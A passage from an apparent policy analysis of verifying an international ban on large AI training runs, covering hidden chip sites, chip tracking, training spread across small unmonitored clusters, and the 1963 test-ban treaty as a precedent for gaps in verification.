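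The first row is a problem from the start. A concealed site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's ban a hundredfold in under four months, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide one. Lowering the limit to 10²³ FLOP would make no difference to such a site. Keeping chips away from it would, and that looks more feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could still track new chips from the factory and monitor known ones even if the compute limits were much lower. If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

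A state could also spread a training run over many small groups of chips, each exempt from monitoring. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce, though a competent state might disguise it. If the parties instead lowered the size limit for exempt groups, inspectors would have to search more places and intrude on more people.

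Governments have accepted such a floor before. The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but, as Scher and colleagues point out, left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and kept improving their weapons.
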